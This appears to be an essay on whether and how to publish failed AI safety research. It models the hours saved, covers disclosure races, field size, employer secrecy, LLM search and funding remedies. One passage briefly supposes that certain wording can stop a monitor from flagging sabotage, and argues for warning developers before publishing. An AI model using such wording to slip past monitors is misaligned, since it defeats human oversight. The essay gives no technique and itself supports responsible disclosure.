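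Authors don't have to choose an outlet at the start. They can write the ten-hour post first and expand it only if the replies show that N is larger than they thought.

A failure report can also do harm if the idea was good but the team built it badly. Suppose the chance of this is 15% and a good idea would be worth 5,000 hours to the field. The field loses the idea only if every interested group believes the report. If there are five groups and each believes it with probability q = 0.3, that almost never happens. With two groups and q = 0.6, it happens 36% of the time, for an expected loss of 270 hours, which is more than the 240 hours the report saves. A persuasive failure report is therefore most harmful when few groups are interested.

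### Why the author's reward is so small

The N × q × H calculation counts only the hours that other people save. The forum post saves five other groups 300 hours in total, while the author spends ten hours on it and gets nothing back except any useful comments.

Authors would benefit if other groups also wrote up their failed projects. Suppose six groups each have one failed idea that the other five would try. If they all write forum posts, each group spends 10 hours writing and saves 300 hours by reading the other five posts. But each group would do better by reading the others' posts and writing none. People who know each other and expect to meet again may keep this exchange going, and a small field like AI safety is more likely to manage it than machine learning as a whole. Newcomers and people about to leave the field have little reason to take part.

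### When rivals learn of each other's failures

Publishing a failure can also change how competing researchers behave. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models this as a game between two researchers considering the same idea, which may be good or bad. Each decides when, if ever, to submit a paper. Submitting has a cost, and a researcher earns a reward only if the idea is good and the rival has not submitted first.

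While two rival researchers wait, either may discover a failure, such as a counterexample to a theorem. This happens only if the idea is bad, so a researcher grows more confident in the idea as time passes without a failure. A researcher who finds one gives up, and the rival may or may not learn of it.

One illustration starts with a 50% chance that the idea is good, a submission cost of 0.7 and a reward of 1. If the idea is bad, each researcher discovers a failure at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time, say a year. A submission breaks even when its author is 70% sure the idea is good. Neither researcher can wait for more certainty, because the rival would submit first.

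If failures are public, both researchers learn from each other's searches as well as their own and submit after about six months, compared with almost 13 months if failures are private. When failures are private, they also have reason to wait even longer, because a rival who has not submitted may have found a failure and quietly given up. Being first is then a bad sign, which economists call the winner's curse.

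With or without disclosure, the researchers submit when they are 70% sure an idea is good, so 30% of submitted ideas are bad. Disclosure makes papers appear sooner but doesn't make them more reliable, and the researchers' expected gain is zero in both cases.

Whether making failures public benefits society depends on how much society gains or loses beyond the researchers' own gains and losses. In this example, public failures are better for society if 70% of its extra benefit from a good paper exceeds 30% of its extra loss from a bad one. Otherwise, private failures are better because they slow researchers down. This second case is plausible, since a safety method that people wrongly trust could do great harm.

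In this model, paying researchers for reporting failures doesn't change when they submit, because competition with rivals still determines the date. The payment matters only because it gets the failures published. A researcher with no rival would respond to the payment by looking for longer.

The case for disclosure is stronger when the runner-up also earns something. Researchers then feel less hurried, expect to gain from the race, and gain more when failures are public. Society is also better off with public failures under a wider range of conditions. Disclosure therefore helps both researchers and society when competition is mild and bad papers don't harm society too much. Karl and colleagues cite this favourable case, but Bobtcheff and colleagues put more weight on the warning that compulsory disclosure may backfire in a fierce race, and they recommend that policymakers soften the competition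 first.

Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) later revised the work and published it in the *RAND Journal of Economics* as *Information disclosure in preemption races*. The revision adds rivals who differ in how open they are. The more secretive rival has an advantage because the other learns nothing from its silence and has to worry that it is hiding a failure. A moderate subsidy for disclosure works best because it maximizes the chance that only one rival discloses. Having only one rival disclose would be an odd aim for research policy, but the secretive rival's advantage is a plausible reason for companies to keep quiet.

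Two assumptions limit what the model can show about abandoned safety projects. First, Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that looking for failures uses no resources, so duplicated work wastes none. They acknowledge that this leaves out the N × q × H benefit. Second, they assume that reviewers never reward a bad idea. In machine learning, a weak baseline can get a bad idea published, and a public record of the failure would help reviewers catch it.

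Competition over most safety ideas is probably mild, because two groups can usually both publish on a similar method. A team that has abandoned an idea is also no longer competing over it, so under the model it has little reason to withhold its results.

### What is different about safety projects

Safety research is a small field, so N is often small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 67 active organisations. More than half of the organisations listed had five people or fewer, and ten had interpretability as their main category. The estimate was based on team pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of intuition, and one commenter argued that such counts tend to miss people and might be too low by 50% to 100%.

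Even if the field doubled in size, few ideas would attract twenty groups. A forum post is the sensible choice for a typical abandoned method, which only one or two groups have worked on. Sparse autoencoders were an exception because many groups worked on them, and their failure on practical tasks justified both a long post and a conference paper.

In a small field, some groups would hear about a failure in conversation anyway, which lowers the value of writing it up. But conversation mostly reaches people who already know each other, and newcomers are the most likely to try an idea that insiders have quietly dropped.

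The number of newcomers is rising quickly. Applications to the MATS training programme have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Many newcomers probably start with similar small experiments, so N can be large for a beginner's idea even when H is small. If thirty newcomers would each spend 20 hours on the same dead end, a forum post with a q of 0.3 saves 180 hours.

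Short fellowships make writing up a failed project even less worthwhile for the author. A three-month fellowship has about 500 working hours, and a conference paper on a failed project would take half of them. When the fellowship ends, the fellow starts another job or applies for one, and nobody is left to answer questions about the code. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, published on his own website, Boris the Brave wrote that on some projects he had "just failed fast, and moved on". He wrote up only the ones he still had something to say about, so even his public list of failures leaves some out.

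Mentors stay longer than fellows and see several projects at once. A mentor with eight fellows could publish one post with a paragraph on each abandoned project, much as Google DeepMind's interpretability team collects its small findings.

#### Employers and secrecy

Some researchers can't publish their work, however great the benefit. In *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?*, a commenter quotes an insider's view of safety work at OpenAI: "Most of the work which is done isn't published". The insider thought the company should release more of it. This is one person's impression, and it covers all safety work, not just failures. But if it is right, many of a well-funded group's failures probably never reach outsiders.

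Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argues instead that safety researchers should choose to keep quiet. Leake's reasoning is that far more people and money go into making AI more capable than into making it safe, so almost any published research may help capabilities. Leake would have researchers ask whether a publication helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and applies this test even to small contributions and to drawing attention to something already public. Since there is no good system for sharing such work privately, Leake suggests that people keep it to themselves.

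Publishing a null result can help capability developers. A careful report that a new training method doesn't raise accuracy would save them weeks. The usual defence of publishing is that AI developers have more ideas than they can use and lack reliable evidence about which ones work. This is a reasonable defence of publishing speculative ideas, but it is weaker for null results, which provide that evidence.

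Most abandoned safety projects are less useful to people working on capabilities. A company that wants a more capable model gains little from learning that a lie detector failed. But if one of the five groups that would have used the lie-detection idea works on capabilities, and each hour it saves counts against the total, the forum post's benefit falls from 300 hours to 180. The benefit would disappear if an hour saved on capabilities did four times as much harm as an hour saved on safety does good. Leake might accept a ratio like that, and people who disagree about publishing often disagree about this number.

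The argument for secrecy is strongest for failures of safety methods already in use. If certain wording can stop a monitor from flagging sabotage, publishing the details shows attackers what to write. Whoever finds the flaw could warn the developers first and publish after they have had time to fix it, as computer security researchers often do. Results on an abandoned method that nobody uses don't need this delay.

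#### Results that go out of date

A null result on one language model may not hold for the next, so it loses value the longer it takes to publish. Suppose the five groups would try the idea at regular intervals over the coming year, after which new models make the result irrelevant. A forum post appears within days and can reach nearly all of them. A conference paper that appears after six months can reach only the last two or three. On average, the paper saves 2.5 × 0.6 × 200 = 300 hours, the same as the forum post, but takes the author 25 times as much work. Posting a preprint when the paper goes to reviewers recovers some of the savings lost to the delay.

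A reported failure can also become misleading as models improve. A method in which one model criticises another's answers might fail because the critic is too weak, then work a year later with a stronger one. Researchers should therefore report the model and the date, and say whether they think a better model would change the result. If they also share the code, others can repeat the test on a newer model without starting from scratch.

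A result probably stays useful for longer if it comes with a tested explanation. The time spent on the explanation is easier to justify for an idea that people will keep returning to than for a trick that suits one generation of models.

### Whether language models can find the failures

Lee argues that scientists were once right to concentrate on sharing what worked, because finding out whether someone had already failed at an idea took longer than trying it. He says failures have become worth publishing now that language models can search and compare huge numbers of reports.

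Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody has published a report of the failure you are about to repeat, and that reading it would save 200 hours. Searching is then worth 10 hours on average. If a thorough search takes 20 hours, it makes sense to skip it and run the experiment, but if a language model can do it in half an hour, it makes sense to search, and more so as more people publish their failures.

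In the N × q × H model, this raises q, which is the chance that a group finds a report multiplied by the chance that it believes the report. Search affects only the first. Suppose a forum post's q of 0.3 comes from a 50% chance of being found and a 60% chance of being believed. For the workshop paper the chances might be 50% and 80%, and for the conference paper about 67% and 90%. If language models raised the chance of finding each to 90%, the net gains at N = 5 would be 530 hours for the post, 660 for the workshop paper and 560 for the conference paper. The workshop paper would overtake the conference paper, whose lead came partly from being more likely to be found.

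Lee acknowledges that he presents no experiment to support the claim, but he proposes one using 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Several models would estimate each trial's chance of success from what was known at the start. Some would get no further information, some would also see related trials that succeeded, some related trials that failed, and some both, with or without an analysis of why the failures happened. He expects that seeing only successes would make the predictions worse, and that failures classified by cause would help most.

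That would be a useful test, but medicine is an easier setting than machine learning. Public registries record many trials and their outcomes, while most abandoned machine learning experiments leave no searchable record. Lee also cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions, but this doesn't show that researchers would choose better projects if they knew about failures.

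Language models also make failed experiments easier to repeat, which weakens Lee's argument. He compares the effort of finding a reported failure with the effort of repeating the experiment, but considers only how models reduce the first. Systems like Sakana AI's can already write and run small machine learning experiments. If trying an idea takes four hours of a researcher's attention instead of 200, a report that saves those four hours is hardly worth writing. Lee's argument is strongest for experiments that remain expensive, such as large training runs and studies with human participants.

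#### The flood of cheap reports

The same models can write thousands of failure reports, which is what worries Lee. A search might return twenty reports on an idea, only two of them careful. If each takes two hours to check, a researcher could need up to 40 hours to find the careful ones. That is worthwhile before a 200-hour project but not before a 20-hour one. Mass-produced reports would therefore first stop researchers from looking up small failures, which make up most of the unpublished failures in machine learning.

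A language model could do some of the checking, but it would need more than the text, because a fluent report can describe an experiment that had a bug or that nobody ran. The most useful evidence is the code and raw results, so that a second system can rerun the code and compare, and the name of a person who will take responsibility for them. If many reports came without either, readers would be less likely to believe any unfamiliar report, including an honest one.

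A report drafted by a model can be useful if it describes an experiment the team really ran and one of the researchers checks it.

### Which remedies change the calculation

Lee observes that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing". A remedy can reduce the burden on authors, increase their reward, or make their reports easier to find and believe.

A short template saves the author time and can also make a report more credible. It might have fields for the gain the team wanted, what the team measured and how precisely, which baseline and model it used, why it stopped, and how sure it is that the idea is at fault. Suppose the template cuts the work from ten hours to four and raises the chance that readers believe the post from 60% to 80%. The post then saves 400 hours instead of 300. The author still gets almost nothing, but some people who would not do 60 hours' work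 for a couple of helpful comments will do four.

Templates still rely on volunteers. *The Missing Half of Science*, an essay by Midzic, Ching and Canal, argues that voluntary platforms, even anonymous ones, fail because busy people have already moved on. It proposes that public funders require a "closed pathway report" when a line of research fails, gives no clear answer or stops early after using a meaningful amount of money. The report would explain what the researchers tried, how, why they stopped, and what others should know before trying something similar. Funders could make it a condition of a grant milestone or the final payment, and could withhold sensitive details for a time.

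This changes the author's calculation more than any other remedy, because not writing up the project would cost the author money. If a funder has 60 grants and every grantee spends ten hours on a note, the notes take 600 hours in total, and two notes that each saved 300 hours would make up for that. Midzic and colleagues also want the reports in a searchable database, which they say could serve AI safety among other fields, and they suggest that grant reviewers check whether applicants have considered earlier failures. That check would raise q by giving applicants a reason to search.

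One weakness of the proposal is that someone who writes only to release a payment may submit two vague paragraphs, which readers will rightly distrust. A funder could reduce this problem by requiring the code and the main numbers. Many abandoned safety projects would also fall below the proposal's funding threshold, and a one-page form would be enough for those.

Prizes raise the author's reward, but only for the few who expect to win. With a $5,000 prize and fifty equally good entries, each author can expect $100. At $50 an hour, that pays for two hours of work, less than it takes to write even a forum post. The winners would probably be surprising and well-explained failures, which already have the best chance of being accepted at a conference. A prize can draw attention to the winning reports and make the practice more respectable, but it won't get many more null results written up.

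Rewarding reports of failure can also encourage false ones. Karl and colleagues would encourage researchers with successful papers to describe what failed along the way, but they don't want reviewers to give extra credit for it, because some researchers might invent "fake failures". They prefer to ask people whose papers are already assured of publication. Winners of machine learning contests often write a paper about their solution, and could add a section on what they tried before it. The organisers of a 2022 contest on counting the animals in sequences of wildlife photographs encouraged participants to share surprising negative results. This takes little extra work when people are already writing a paper, but other researchers may not think to look there for negative results.

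Funders can cover the author's cost directly by paying for the time. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher preferred small grants of this sort to a full registry. At $50 an hour, a forum post costs $500, a workshop paper $3,000 and a conference paper $12,500. A funder with $12,500 could buy one conference paper, four workshop papers or 25 forum posts, which at N = 5 would save other groups 600, 1,600 and 7,500 hours respectively. The posts are clearly the best buy if there are 25 failures worth reporting. Longer papers make sense for the few failures that many groups care about, particularly when the money pays for an experiment to find out what went wrong.

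The payment has to come at the right time, because a fellow who has started a new job often can't spare 60 hours, even at a good rate. Training programmes could keep the last week of a fellowship free for writing up whatever didn't work. That would give each fellow about 40 hours, enough for a forum post and perhaps one diagnostic experiment while the code is still fresh in their mind.

Money doesn't help a researcher whose employer forbids publication. A laboratory could approve a template in advance, with fields for the method, the baseline and the result but none for model details or customer data. Staff could then publish a failed safety experiment after a quick check by a manager. The laboratory would give up some of the advantage that Bobtcheff and colleagues attribute to the more secretive rival, though that advantage is probably small for a safety method it has already abandoned.
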